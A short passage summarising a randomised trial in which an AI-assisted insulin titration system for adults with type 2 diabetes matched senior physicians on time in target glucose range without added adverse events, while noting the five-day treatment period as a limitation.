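*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports stronger evidence for AI-assisted dosing, from a randomised trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes. The AI system's results were not inferior to those of senior physicians, and it did not increase the risk of adverse events. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time within the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the physician group (95%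 confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points). Treatment lasted five days, too short to show how the system would perform as its patients or the way doctors use it gradually changed.
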